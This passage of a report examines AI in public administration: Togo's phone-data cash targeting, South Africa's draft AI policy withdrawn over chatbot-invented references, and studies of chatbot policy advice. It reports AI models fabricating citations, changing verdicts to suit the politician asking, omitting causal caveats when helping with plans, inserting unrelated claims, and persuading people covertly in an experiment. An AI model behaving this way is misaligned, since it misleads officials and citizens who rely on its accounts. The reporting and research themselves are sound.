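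Togo's government launched the cash programme Novissi ("solidarity" in Ewe) on 8 April 2020, about a month after the country's first COVID-19 cases. The government had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, had not recorded wealth. But it had updated its voter register in late 2019, for which voters had stated where they lived and what work they did. Informal workers around the capital, Lomé, could dial a code on any mobile phone, enter their voter number and receive about $20 a month by mobile money for three months. About 510,000 people did so.

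This phase used no machine learning, and the government built the system in a few weeks. The government then wanted to pay the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units, but it had neither the detailed poverty map nor the measure of each person's means that this required.

### From phone records to payments

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, published in the journal Nature, describe the method:

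1. **Ranking places.** The researchers took public estimates of the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo, which a machine-learning model had produced from satellite images. They averaged the squares, weighted by population, to rank the cantons.
2. **Interviewing a sample.** In September 2020 Togo's statistics institute, INSEED, telephoned people who seemed to live in the 100 poorest cantons and obtained 8,915 usable interviews. A 40-minute call was too short to measure consumption. The researchers instead estimated it with a 12-trait proxy means test, fitted to a national survey from 2018–19.
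3. **Learning from phone records.** Togo's two mobile operators supplied records of calls, texts, data use and mobile-money payments. The researchers turned these into roughly 1,000 measures per subscriber, such as how many contacts a person had and how often they called at night. An algorithm then learned which patterns went with low estimated consumption among the people interviewed.
4. **Scoring subscribers.** The model estimated daily consumption for everyone who had recently used a phone.
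5. **Registering and paying.** Applicants dialled in with a voter card from an eligible canton. If their phone number was on the list of poor subscribers, they received mobile money.

About 138,500 people received payments in the rural phase between November 2020 and August 2021, after the government added the next 100 poorest cantons. Most recipients in the first group got $13 to $16 a month for five months.

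Togo's government set the goals, ran the registration system and brought in the mobile operators. GiveDirectly, an American charity that gives cash to poor people, provided the money. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Northwestern University and the University of Mannheim built and tested the model. *Scaling Up Social Assistance Where Data Is Scarce*, a World Bank review by Okamura, Ohlenburg and Tesliuc (2024), found that the first payments came eight to nine months after the political decision, about half the time a conventional targeted programme takes.

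Neither account describes an official reviewing anyone's score. The state deferred to the model completely, so the important question is whether the model was better than the alternatives.

### What the model beat

Aiken and colleagues simulated paying the poorest 29% of people, the share that the rural budget could cover. They compared the results for the rural programme, using the phone survey, and for a hypothetical nationwide one, using 4,171 households from the 2018–19 survey. In each simulation, the number of people paid equals the number counted as poor, so every poor person missed means a payment to someone less poor, and the exclusion and inclusion errors are equal.

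| Who gets paid first | Error, rural programme | Error, nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores from the phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (40 larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Informal workers, Novissi's original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers | 59% | 48% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Lowest scores on a ten-question household scorecard | no data | 40% |
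| Lowest scores on a proxy means test | no data | 37% |
| Winners of a lottery | 70% | 71% |

The phone model beat both kinds of geographic targeting the government was considering. The 4–21% gain in the published summary is the share by which error fell. In percentage points, the gain over targeting by canton was 2 nationwide and 14 in the rural programme. Novissi's original rule did worse than a lottery at finding the poorest, because the government had designed it for people the lockdown had put out of work.

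The household methods would have made far fewer errors than the model, but Togo had no registry with the answers they required. The 37% figure is also a best case, because the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same survey.

Paying farm workers first did about as well as the phone model nationwide, though its error was six points higher in the rural programme. The rule needs only the occupations in the voter register and a survey showing which occupations are poorest. Togo already had both, but nobody considered the rule in 2020. An official could have run it without outside help and checked it by hand. Compared with this rule, the phone records let the government reach about six more poor people in every hundred in the rural programme.

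The rural figures also have a weakness, because they measure accuracy against a formula, the proxy means test, instead of measured consumption. The formula explained 48% of the variation in consumption nationwide, and a version fitted only to rural households explained just 17%. When Aiken and colleagues used the formula as the truth in the nationwide simulation, every method looked more accurate than it did against measured consumption, so the real rural error was probably above 53%. The ranking of methods seems more reliable, because the phone model still clearly beat targeting by canton among rural households with measured consumption.

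Much of the model's accuracy came from data on where people lived. In the phone survey, its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the formula's estimates, compared with 0.35 for a version using only location data. Still, *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026), which covers four countries including Togo, found that models using all the phone data substantially outperformed simple location-based ones.

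Cost strengthens the case for the phone model. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) found, using data from Togo and Bangladesh, that proxy means tests were the most accurate method but phone targeting was more cost-effective when a programme had little money for each household it screened. The rural phase had about $4 million for 154,238 registrants, or $26 each, which would have left little to pay interviewers. Choosing the phone model was therefore reasonable, given how little time and data the government had.

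### People the error rate leaves out

The 53% covers only phone users in the selected cantons. In the 2018–19 survey, 71% of rural men owned a phone but only 33% of rural women did. Households that gave the surveyors no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that did. But people could share a handset if each had their own SIM card, and 52% of rural recipients were women. Aiken and colleagues found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, but they tested this only on households with active phones, which they classified by the sex of the household head.

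Registration excluded more people than the model did. About 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of them eventually succeeded, after four tries on average, so only about 29% of voters registered. The model correctly identified 61% of the poor people in the phone survey who had registered. If poor voters registered at the average rate, then of every 100, about 71 never completed registration, the model turned away 11, and 18 were paid. Even a perfect model would have reached only the 29 who registered. Poor voters may have registered at a slightly higher rate, because applicants were somewhat poorer than other people.

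Another problem was that 27% of registrations came from SIM cards with no recent activity, so the model had no score for them.

Survey respondents agreed to let the researchers link their answers to their phone records, and applicants agreed to let the ministry check their numbers. But the model also scored millions of subscribers who had agreed to neither, and the programme sent texts inviting those it had selected in the target areas to register. Neither Aiken nor Okamura describes anyone asking these subscribers for permission. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and kept the records on secure university servers, though they acknowledged that people can sometimes be identified from coded data.

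Neither account describes a way to appeal against a score. In Jordan, a family could at least correct a wrong record. A Novissi applicant would have had to dispute a prediction based on about 1,000 measures of phone use, all of which might be accurate. A better remedy is to assess rejected people in another way, as GiveDirectly did when it later used the method in Malawi. Its staff went door to door in the target villages to find and enrol people the phone system had missed.

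### Whether Togo could have repeated the audit

Togo could have done the most useful part itself. INSEED had carried out both surveys and held the data, so with the list of recipients it could have run the kind of system audit Jordan's formula needs, without any machine learning.

Such an audit would also have examined the people Novissi actually paid, whereas the published one simulated payments to survey respondents. The researchers had planned a large in-person survey for early 2021 but postponed it when COVID-19 surged. Okamura and colleagues reported that, as of 2024, nobody had checked the rural programme's targeting after the fact.

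Rebuilding or correcting the model would have been harder. The operators let the researchers analyse phone records, but let the ministry check only whether an applicant's number was on the eligible list. The ministry would have needed a new agreement with the operators and people who could do the analysis. In *Supporting Social Protection through Digital Innovation*, Innovations for Poverty Action, a research non-profit that had worked on Novissi, notes gaps in the Togolese government's capacity for data analysis.

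The researchers had an interest in showing that their model worked, but they still published the results for farm workers and household formulas, which is the best thing about the arrangement. Their paper came out in March 2022, seven months after the rural payments ended, so it was more useful to other governments than to the Togolese officials who had already relied on the model. In Kenya, the consultants reported before the launch, and the government went ahead anyway.

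Published accounts of the model's accuracy can still mislead. Okamura and colleagues write that the phone method reached about 54% of the poor, but in the chart they reproduce, that figure is for an index of household assets. The phone method's figure is 50% in the nationwide simulation and 47% for the rural programme. Two summaries by J-PAL, a poverty-research network that helped fund the work, repeat the 4–21% gain but leave out the comparison with farm workers. A ministry relying on these summaries could easily have rated the model more highly than its builders' results justified.

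Officials don't seem to have shown automation bias here, since the model they adopted beat the options they had considered. But they depended on the researchers to measure the model's accuracy and to decide what to compare it with.

### How quickly the predictions go out of date

Aiken and colleagues also tested how well the model would have chosen recipients in 2020 if they had trained it on the 2018–19 survey and used 2019 phone records. Exclusion errors rose by five to seven percentage points, which would cancel most of the model's lead over targeting by prefecture and roughly all of its lead over paying farm workers first. The surveys also differed in method and location, so the age of the data may not explain the whole increase. The model also could not have scored 21% of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey from the older records, because those numbers had not been on the network in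 2019.

Household formulas also become less accurate over time. In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) used surveys from four African countries over ten years and found that errors rose from 42.4% by an average of 1.7 percentage points for every year without an update, which would bring them to about 56% after eight years. Outdated information about households reduced accuracy about three times as much as outdated weights. They recommend updating both every one to three years, while governments typically wait five to eight.

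Phone records stay current because operators collect new ones constantly. But the link between phone use and poverty changes, and relearning it requires new interviews and people who can retrain the model. If a government receives such a model once and has no one who can retrain it, the model loses much of its value within about two years.

Phone predictions also cannot replace surveys for judging whether a programme works. In a randomised trial of Novissi, Aiken (2023) found that surveys showed improvements in food security and mental health from the payments, but estimates from phone data did not show similar gains. The model was better at distinguishing richer people from poorer ones than at detecting a change in someone's circumstances. This is a serious limit in a crisis, when the people who need help may be those who have just lost their income.

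### What Togo has done since

Togo's next large urban programme did not use phone records to choose recipients. With money from the World Bank and the French Development Agency, the government extended an older safety-net project to about 33,000 households in Greater Lomé. It ranked neighbourhoods using satellite and crowd-sourced data, and residents of the 45 most deprived could register in person. Staff then scored households with a short questionnaire and asked the community to confirm the results. The project also surveyed households' consumption to test each stage of selection, and asked permission to link their answers to phone records. Okamura and colleagues had no results from this test in 2024.

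Novissi's registration and payment system has lasted longer than its phone model. According to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*, the system is now a central part of the national safety-net project. GiveDirectly adapted the targeting method for Malawi and Bangladesh. In Malawi, the charity checked the method against the measured consumption of 2,000 households. When the target was the poorest 30%, the phone model missed 58% of them and a proxy means test missed 45%.

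The government has also tried to build its own expertise. Its identification agency set up a research unit inside the digital ministry with Innovations for Poverty Action, and the Togo Data Lab aims to strengthen data skills across the administration, according to Togo First's *Togo Hosts Inaugural Data Infrastructure for Development Conference*. allAfrica's *Togo* (2026) reported that more than six million people had enrolled for a biometric digital identity by 29 September 2026, with only the Kara region left to cover. Enrolment would make duplicate claims easier to detect in a future emergency, though an identity number does not show whether its holder is poor.

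The outside researchers gave Togo a quick way to choose recipients and an unusually frank account of its errors. They did not leave the ministry with its own access to the phone records, and there is no public evidence that its staff could retrain the model alone. But Togo may not need to retrain it. allAfrica's *Togo* (2026) reported on 2 September that INSEED is collecting a new national survey of living conditions between September and December 2026, with support from the World Bank and the West African monetary union. INSEED's own statisticians could use those data to fit a household formula, compare it with paying farm workers first, and publish the errors.

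## South Africa's draft AI policy and its invented references

On 26 April 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft national policy on AI, which a chatbot had helped to produce, because its reference list included academic papers that do not exist. Anyone with a search engine could have found the error, whereas outsiders needed survey data and statisticians to find out how often the formulas that scored households in Jordan, Kenya and Togo were wrong.

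### From Cabinet approval to withdrawal

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, which wrote the policy, published a framework in August 2024 and received 32 submissions on it. In February 2026 officials told Parliament that the draft would go to a committee of economic departments, then to a Cabinet committee and then to Cabinet, according to Acts Online's *Draft National Policy on Artificial Intelligence Progresses to Economic Cluster* (2026). On 25 March Cabinet approved the draft for public comment, in a decision combined with a special sitting on 1 April.

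The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published its *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) in the Government Gazette on 10 April. The draft has 86 pages and 67 references. The department described the drafting as "phased, consultative, and evidence-based" and gave the public until 10 June to comment.

On 24 April, two weeks after the draft was published, News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) reported that at least six of the policy's references were made up, and named five. One cited an "AI Policy Journal" of which the reporters could find no trace. The others cited real journals that had never published the articles. The managing editor of the South African Journal of Philosophy said nobody called Burman, the supposed lead author of one paper, had ever written for it.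 At about the same time, Tyronne McCrindle, who runs the civic group Article One, heard about a fictitious journal in the list, looked more closely and found six false sources. In *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, he recalls telling the minister about them while asking for more time to comment.

The department first told News24 that it was looking into "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance of the policy. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from SAnews, the government's news agency, reported that Malatsi said two days later that the failure had damaged the draft's integrity and credibility. He said the most likely explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, and a notice in the Gazette made it formal on 12 June.

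### Where the references came from

Parliament's communications committee questioned the minister and his officials on 26 May. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* gives the fullest account of the hearing. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said two officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft policy, which they had not disclosed during drafting. But she traced the false references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish into English and used as background.

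The committee's chair, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, asked whether the officials had really copied fictitious references from a Chilean document into South Africa's national policy. Jordan-Dyani replied that this was part of the investigation, according to Joburg ETC's *Suspended officials and fake references*.

The Chilean explanation is hard to accept as it stands. Four of the five invented papers that News24 named have titles about South Africa, and the fifth is about Africa. A Chilean document would have little reason to cite any of them. An AI tool may have added or altered the titles when officials translated the text or adapted it to their own country, though nobody has confirmed this. Dirk Brand, a part-time lecturer at Stellenbosch University, said in Currency's *SA's AI policy needs a reboot* that somebody had probably put a nearly finished document through a language model without checking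 the output.

ChatGPT counts as an imported AI adviser, but its foreign origin does not seem to have mattered. A South African chatbot could have made the same mistake, and officials could have caught it the same way.

### How little checking it would have taken

If six of the 67 references were false, a reviewer who looked up ten at random would have had a 64% chance of finding at least one. Looking up 20 would have raised the chance to 89%.

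A reviewer could have done better by checking the journal articles listed without a web address or a DOI, the permanent identifier that most journals give their papers. There are eight of these, including all five papers News24 named, so checking any four would have turned up at least one of the five. Each check means searching for a title or opening the contents page of a journal issue, which takes a few minutes.

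When an MP asked whether the government had the ability to lead AI policy, Malatsi answered, "The truth of the matter is we don't." Even if that is so, an official who knew nothing about machine learning could still have found the false papers.

South Africa also has more expertise than most of the states discussed so far. After the withdrawal, its national science academy, ASSAf (2026), called for more scientific rigour and expert oversight. ASSAf and the country's Centre for AI Research had already commented on the 2024 framework, and both appear in the reference list. The department had consulted people who would have recognised a fake journal article, but there is no sign that it asked any of them to check the final list.

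Malatsi told the committee that nobody had raised a red flag at any stage and that his office had not verified each reference, ITWeb reported. According to Schutters (2026) in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, he said in September that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onwards. He also admitted that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography", which Whitehead (2026) used as a headline.

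These statements are compatible because people who review a policy usually read the proposals and skip the reference list. That used to be sensible. Inventing a believable reference took effort and risked a career, so a reference that looked right nearly always was. A chatbot can now invent one without effort, so a convincing list is no longer good evidence that anyone has read the papers in it.

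Having so many reviewers may have made things worse. The draft passed through the department, the minister's office and two committees before it reached Cabinet, and each could assume that an earlier reviewer had checked the sources. Skitka found something similar in the flight simulator, where adding a second crew member did not reduce errors.

### Automation bias or ordinary carelessness

The reviewers can't have shown automation bias, since they trusted their colleagues and nobody had told them that a machine was involved. Only the people who used ChatGPT could have given its output too much weight, and the evidence that they did is thin. They may have believed the references were real, or suspected a problem and run out of time. An expert quoted in The Citizen's *AI hallucination forces policy withdrawal, but expert frames it as governance lesson* thought the user "wasn't experienced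 enough" to know that the references were false. The list would have been the same in each case, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

A lack of knowledge about chatbots may therefore have caused the original error, but it can't explain why the error remained after four further rounds of review. Malatsi accepted that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

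### What followed

In early May the department suspended two unnamed officials while it investigated. Several MPs feared that the officials would become scapegoats for a document that many others had approved. Jordan-Dyani said that suspension did not imply guilt and that she expected to finish the process within 60 days. The investigation was still open in mid-June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

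Malatsi also appointed seven unpaid outside experts, led by Benjamin Rosman, a professor at the University of the Witwatersrand, to review the policy. The department still does the drafting. Officials must now disclose when they use AI, and the department wants ways to verify documents without relying on disclosure. The second measure matters more because, as Malatsi pointed out, some people will fail to disclose their use of AI, whether intentionally or not. The department was exposed because it had no other check.

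The redraft has slipped repeatedly. In May, the plan was to send it to Cabinet by November and publish it in January 2027. By October, the department was aiming to reach Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). On 24 November, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the officials doing the work had told the communications committee they had no mandate to brief it. By then, MPs were considering a separate AI law.

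### The same mistake elsewhere

South Africa's Department of Home Affairs also suspended two senior officials over the use of AI in a white paper, according to BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy*. Richer governments have made the same mistake. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations embarrassed governments.

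Two of the best-known cases are from the United States and Australia. In May 2025 the American news site NOTUS found that a White House report on children's health cited seven sources that did not seem to exist. The health department corrected what it called minor citation and formatting errors and said the substance was unchanged. South Africa's department said almost exactly the same thing a year later. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for a review of the Australian government's automated system for penalising welfare recipients. The review's AI-generated errors included references to nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Australian department also said that the recommendations stood.

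Christopher Rudge, an academic who works on welfare law, found the Australian errors after publication. Like News24 and NOTUS, he was outside the government. The United States and Australia have far more specialists than South Africa, and Deloitte sells expertise, so a shortage of technical staff is a poor explanation for this kind of failure. Published cases can't show how common such failures are, though, because they include only the documents that somebody checked.

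### Errors that a search can't find

Invented references are unusually easy to catch because a reader only has to check whether the paper exists. A real paper may still fail to support the sentence that cites it, and someone has to read the paper to find out. Real passages misled some of Chanda's physicians in this way. A set of accurate citations can also leave out the best opposing evidence, and only a person who knows the subject is likely to notice. Chatbots used for policy advice can make all three kinds of error, and each is much harder to check for than the one before.

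The false papers showed that the department had cited articles without looking them up, let alone reading them. If the officials had used a tool that searched the web, it would probably have given them real papers. Nobody could then have quickly told that the officials had not read them, and the draft might now be policy. A list of real references is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the content.

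Some of the genuine references were harder for the public to check than the fake ones. Of the 67 entries, 28 are submissions on the 2024 framework from bodies such as Microsoft, Huawei and the banking association. McCrindle asked the minister for copies of all the submissions to see how much companies had influenced the policy, which suggests that the public could not read them. A reporter can show in minutes that a journal article does not exist, but can't judge a claim that rests on a submission they can't read.

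The department's first defence, that the false references did not affect the policy's substance, may have been true. The proposals cannot have come from papers that do not exist, so deleting the six entries would not have changed them. Schutters (2026), in *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations*, reports that the problem affected three of the policy's six pillars, but the article's prime example is a paper that is not in the gazetted reference list.

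Critics also raised objections to the draft unrelated to its references. McCrindle objected that the department had not addressed jurisdiction over global technology companies, although Google and Meta were already arguing, in a dispute with the country's Information Regulator, that South African law did not apply to them. The draft says that foreign AI providers should have to meet local accountability standards, but the passage gives no way to enforce this. Ndzendze (2026), in *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation*, complained that the department had ignored AI's effect on international links between universities.

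The department also proposed an AI Insurance Superfund to compensate people harmed by AI, but left the funding of its proposed institutions to a later stage. According to The Citizen, the superfund was modelled on South Africa's Road Accident Fund, which is itself in difficulty. Whether the country should copy that fund depends on who would pay, how many claims there would be and what went wrong with the original. Someone checking only the bibliography would not have come across these questions.

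The expert panel could raise them, since its brief includes challenging policy positions and assessing the evidence behind those positions. The panel is also supposed to replace the flawed citations, according to Polity's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). Replacing them is the riskier task. Someone who looks for a real paper to attach to an existing sentence is doing much the same job as the chatbot did, and the sentence will be no better supported unless they are prepared to delete it if no paper supports it.

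## Chatbots as policy advisers to ministers and officials

Most policy advice from a chatbot is harder to check than South Africa's invented references. A minister who asks how to lower food prices may get five sensible options, all described accurately, and never hear of a sixth. Nobody can count the errors in such advice the way the Lahore researchers did, but researchers can still measure whether the advice changes for no good reason and whether it sways its readers.

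### What officials ask chatbots

IDinsight, the consultancy that evaluated Kenya's premium model, also works with the parliaments of Kenya, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Its *Ensuring responsible AI adoption in African parliaments* reports that parliamentary staff were choosing public AI tools on their own judgement, with little monitoring of the data they entered and no consistent way to catch invented content. The consultancy would like to supply some of these parliaments with AI tools, so it has an interest in the subject.

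AI can mislead policymakers by rewording what people said, as well as by inventing content. Kenya's Parliamentary Centre collected the main concerns of 500 young people and used AI to put them into less polarising language for members of parliament. The rewording may have been fair, but an MP who reads only the result can't tell what it removed.

Richer governments use chatbots for similar work, and outsiders know little about what officials type into them. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group based in Germany and Switzerland, tried to find out. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) describes the group's freedom-of-information requests for the prompts that the German chancellor, digital minister and research minister had entered in their official capacities.

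The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his official role. But Wildberger had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often used them, Claude in particular, for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. He would give the chatbot unsorted ideas, ask for a structure and two or three more ideas, think about the answer and reply to it, usually four or five times. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, and the chancellery had not answered when AlgorithmWatch published in April 2026.

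Both of Wildberger's accounts can be true if the ministry counts thinking with a chatbot as private use. In that case, the public can't obtain the conversations most likely to shape policy. Britain released seven of its technology secretary's ChatGPT prompts to the magazine New Scientist, but rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious".

### How the wording of a question changes the answer

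AlgorithmWatch had no real prompts, so it wrote ones that officials might use. Its researchers automatically sent many versions to language models, changing details such as the minister's name or the source of an argument, and compared the answers. Other models did much of the comparison, and people checked some of it.

In one test, a policy analyst asked a chatbot for replies to two emails before a parliamentary hearing on regulating AI. One was from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician who supported strong rules and worried that large companies would otherwise entrench their power. The other was from the office of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right leader, and raised concerns about the cost of complying with sweeping rules. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported and said they wanted to acknowledge uncertainties. The reply to Esken's office was that the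 evidence favoured strong regulation, and the reply to Merz's office was that it favoured caution about sweeping regulation, both with medium confidence.

Marsh attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But the emails also stated opposite worries, so the model may have responded to those rather than the names. The distinction hardly matters in a ministry, because officials usually know what their minister wants, and much of the guidance that AlgorithmWatch reviewed advises them to put such context in their prompts.

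A second test changed only the source of an argument that climate science demands the use of nuclear power. When the prompt attributed the argument to an economics institute at ETH Zurich, a university, the model rated its strength at 0.78 out of 1. When the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power, the rating fell to 0.58. The stated reason was that the foundation was very unlikely to have made this argument.

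It is reasonable to doubt that an opponent of nuclear power argued in its favour, but the argument is equally strong whoever makes it. Many people would find it more convincing from an opponent, who must have had a good reason to change position. An official who asked a chatbot to sort submissions by credibility could therefore unknowingly mark down the most informative ones.

Marsh calls this small study preliminary and doesn't name the models or report how many prompts changed the verdict. Sometimes a similar change had no effect, and sometimes the model pointed out that the prompt was asking it to support a particular view. The tests show that a verdict on the evidence can flip, but not how often.

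### Doubts that drop out of practical advice

A chatbot can also mislead by leaving out a doubt it would raise in another setting. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested four models on six cases where two things occurred together but the evidence did not show that one caused the other. For example, consultants at one firm wrote reports 40% faster after the firm adopted AI, but it may have improved its working methods at the same time.

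Each case had an academic version, which asked whether the data showed cause and effect, and a practical version, which asked for advice on a business decision. Okumura ran every version ten times on each model, for 480 answers in all. A separate run of Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models tested, scored the answers from 0 to 3. An answer counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which meant naming a specific alternative explanation. Okumura also scored 50 answers by hand and agreed with the model on 90% of them.

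In a second experiment, Okumura followed each practical answer with one more request, to reconsider the judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships".

| Model | Cautious, academic question | Cautious, practical question | Cautious after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
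| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Okumura concludes that the models can identify the problem but stop mentioning it when the user wants practical help. The drop in mentions is very large, but the two versions of each question differed in more than tone. In five of the six cases the practical version left out the data, so the model had no figure to flag as weak evidence. One asked how to present AI to the board as a way of making decisions faster, without mentioning any survey.

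Only the report-writing case repeated its statistic in the practical version, and it produced 34 of the 35 cautious practical answers. Three of the models were cautious all ten times there, and Gemini was cautious four times. That case also asked "How should we judge this?", which invites critical thinking, so it is unclear whether the data or the wording led to the caution.

The study is therefore weak evidence that models overlook flaws in data they can see, but better evidence that they rarely express doubts about a plan when asked to help carry it out. Only one of the other 200 practical answers contained a specific doubt about whether the plan would have the expected effect. All the cases were about companies adopting AI, and all the prompts were in Japanese, so the rates may differ for public policy or other languages.

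The following example uses invented figures to show how such an omission could harm a ministry. An agriculture ministry has subsidised fertiliser in 50 of its 100 districts and has the maize yields in tonnes per hectare.

| | Subsidised districts | Other districts |
|---|---|---|
| Wet districts | 2.8 (40 districts) | 2.7 (10 districts) |
| Dry districts | 1.6 (10 districts) | 1.5 (40 districts) |
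| Average | 2.56 | 1.74 |

An official who has only the bottom row could ask, "Does this show that the subsidy raises yields?" Okumura's results suggest that a model would very probably reply that the ministry may have chosen better districts to begin with. The official could instead ask, "We want to extend the subsidy to every district. How should we present this to Cabinet?" The model would then probably write a well-organised case for expansion that leads with a gain of 0.82 tonnes, or 47%.

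The subsidy adds 0.1 tonnes per hectare in wet and dry districts alike. The rest of the gap exists because the ministry put most of the subsidy in wet districts. If the fertiliser for one hectare costs the same as 0.4 tonnes of maize, the programme seems to return twice its cost but returns only a quarter of it. The 47% figure is correct, so checking the briefing's numbers would not reveal the problem. Someone has to ask how the ministry chose the districts, which an economist would do out of habit.

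### Differences between suppliers and languages

If a model's advice depends on who built it, a government that imports the model may also import a point of view. The International Growth Centre, a research organisation that works with governments in poorer countries, warns in *From promise to practice* that models learn mainly from North American and European text, perform worse in non-European languages and default to Western norms and categories. The paper mentions evaluations that document the gaps for African languages, but gives no figures for policy advice.

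In Okumura's test, models from the American suppliers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not differ by more than chance in how often they raised doubts in practical answers. After the follow-up request, however, Google's Gemini still missed the problem in about a quarter of cases, while the others missed it in 7% or fewer. Okumura suggests that Gemini may have handled the Japanese prompts differently. Because the test used only one language, it cannot separate differences between suppliers from differences in language skills.

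*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compares how persuasive an American model and a Chinese one are, not which way they lean. In a survey experiment, people talked to a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody. Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56, with overlapping margins of error. A shift of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions are spread, would take an average person past about 84% of the others.

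None of this shows that a ministry would get different policy advice from an American model than from a Chinese one, or by asking in English rather than Swahili. Different advice seems likely on questions that involve a supplier's government, but those are a small part of what most ministries ask.

Suppliers can also change a model's answers after a government has started using it. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on other subjects, including baseball. That change was obvious, but an official would be much less likely to notice one that only made one kind of policy sound a little better. Hosting a model on the government's own servers would prevent unannounced updates, but the model would keep any slant it had from training.

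### One model in many ministries

Governments have long copied each other's ideas, including mistaken ones. The World Bank spread the proxy means test to dozens of countries, and the formula overestimates the means of the poorest wherever governments use it. A popular chatbot could spread an error faster, and without anyone deciding to adopt it.

Suppose 20 ministries face the same yes/no question and each has an adviser who is right 90% of the time. If the advisers' errors are independent, two ministries will get bad advice on average. If all 20 use the same model and receive the same answer, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that every ministry gets bad advice and a 90% chance that none does.

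The ministries also lose a way of checking. When two independent advisers agree, they are both right with probability 0.81 and both wrong with probability 0.01, so their shared answer is right about 99% of the time. When two ministries unknowingly consult the same model, their agreement adds nothing, and the answer is still right 90% of the time. More generally, let λ be the chance that one answer merely duplicates the other, p the adviser's accuracy and q = 1 − p. The chance that an agreed answer is right is

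[λp + (1 − λ)p²] / [λ + (1 − λ)(p² + q²)].

With p = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, this is 94%. Officials who compare notes with a neighbouring country would tend to overestimate how much they had learned. Marsh describes the same risk within a single government, where officials who prompt a chatbot in similar ways may mistake its repeated answer for a consensus.

The value of λ in practice is unknown. AlgorithmWatch's tests suggest it is below 1 even for a single model, because small changes in wording can produce different answers. But using another supplier's model does not necessarily bring λ close to zero. In Okumura's study, models from three companies failed to raise specific doubts in 199 of 200 answers to practical questions that left out the data.

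The American tariffs of April 2025 may be an example of policy based on an answer that different chatbots share. Observers worked out the formula behind the tariff rates and found that several chatbots gave the same one when asked how to fix trade deficits. Marsh concedes that nobody can prove the administration took the formula from a chatbot. The chatbots' answers included warnings that the formula was simplistic and risky, so if officials used a chatbot, they ignored its warning.

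One advantage of a shared model is that the supplier can fix a known fault for every user at once. But somebody has to find the fault first, and the ministries least able to find faults rely on others to do it.

### How far slanted advice moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models instructed to change people's opinions with human persuaders, in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI models moved them about 13 points.

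The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points against 5.4 for the better informed. A ministry without specialists resembles the less informed group, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test officials.

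Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's opinions. They built a chatbot service and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. These participants' opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. Others had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On a specific proposal for $1,500 a month, opinions shifted by about 1 percentage point in the first group and 21 in the second.

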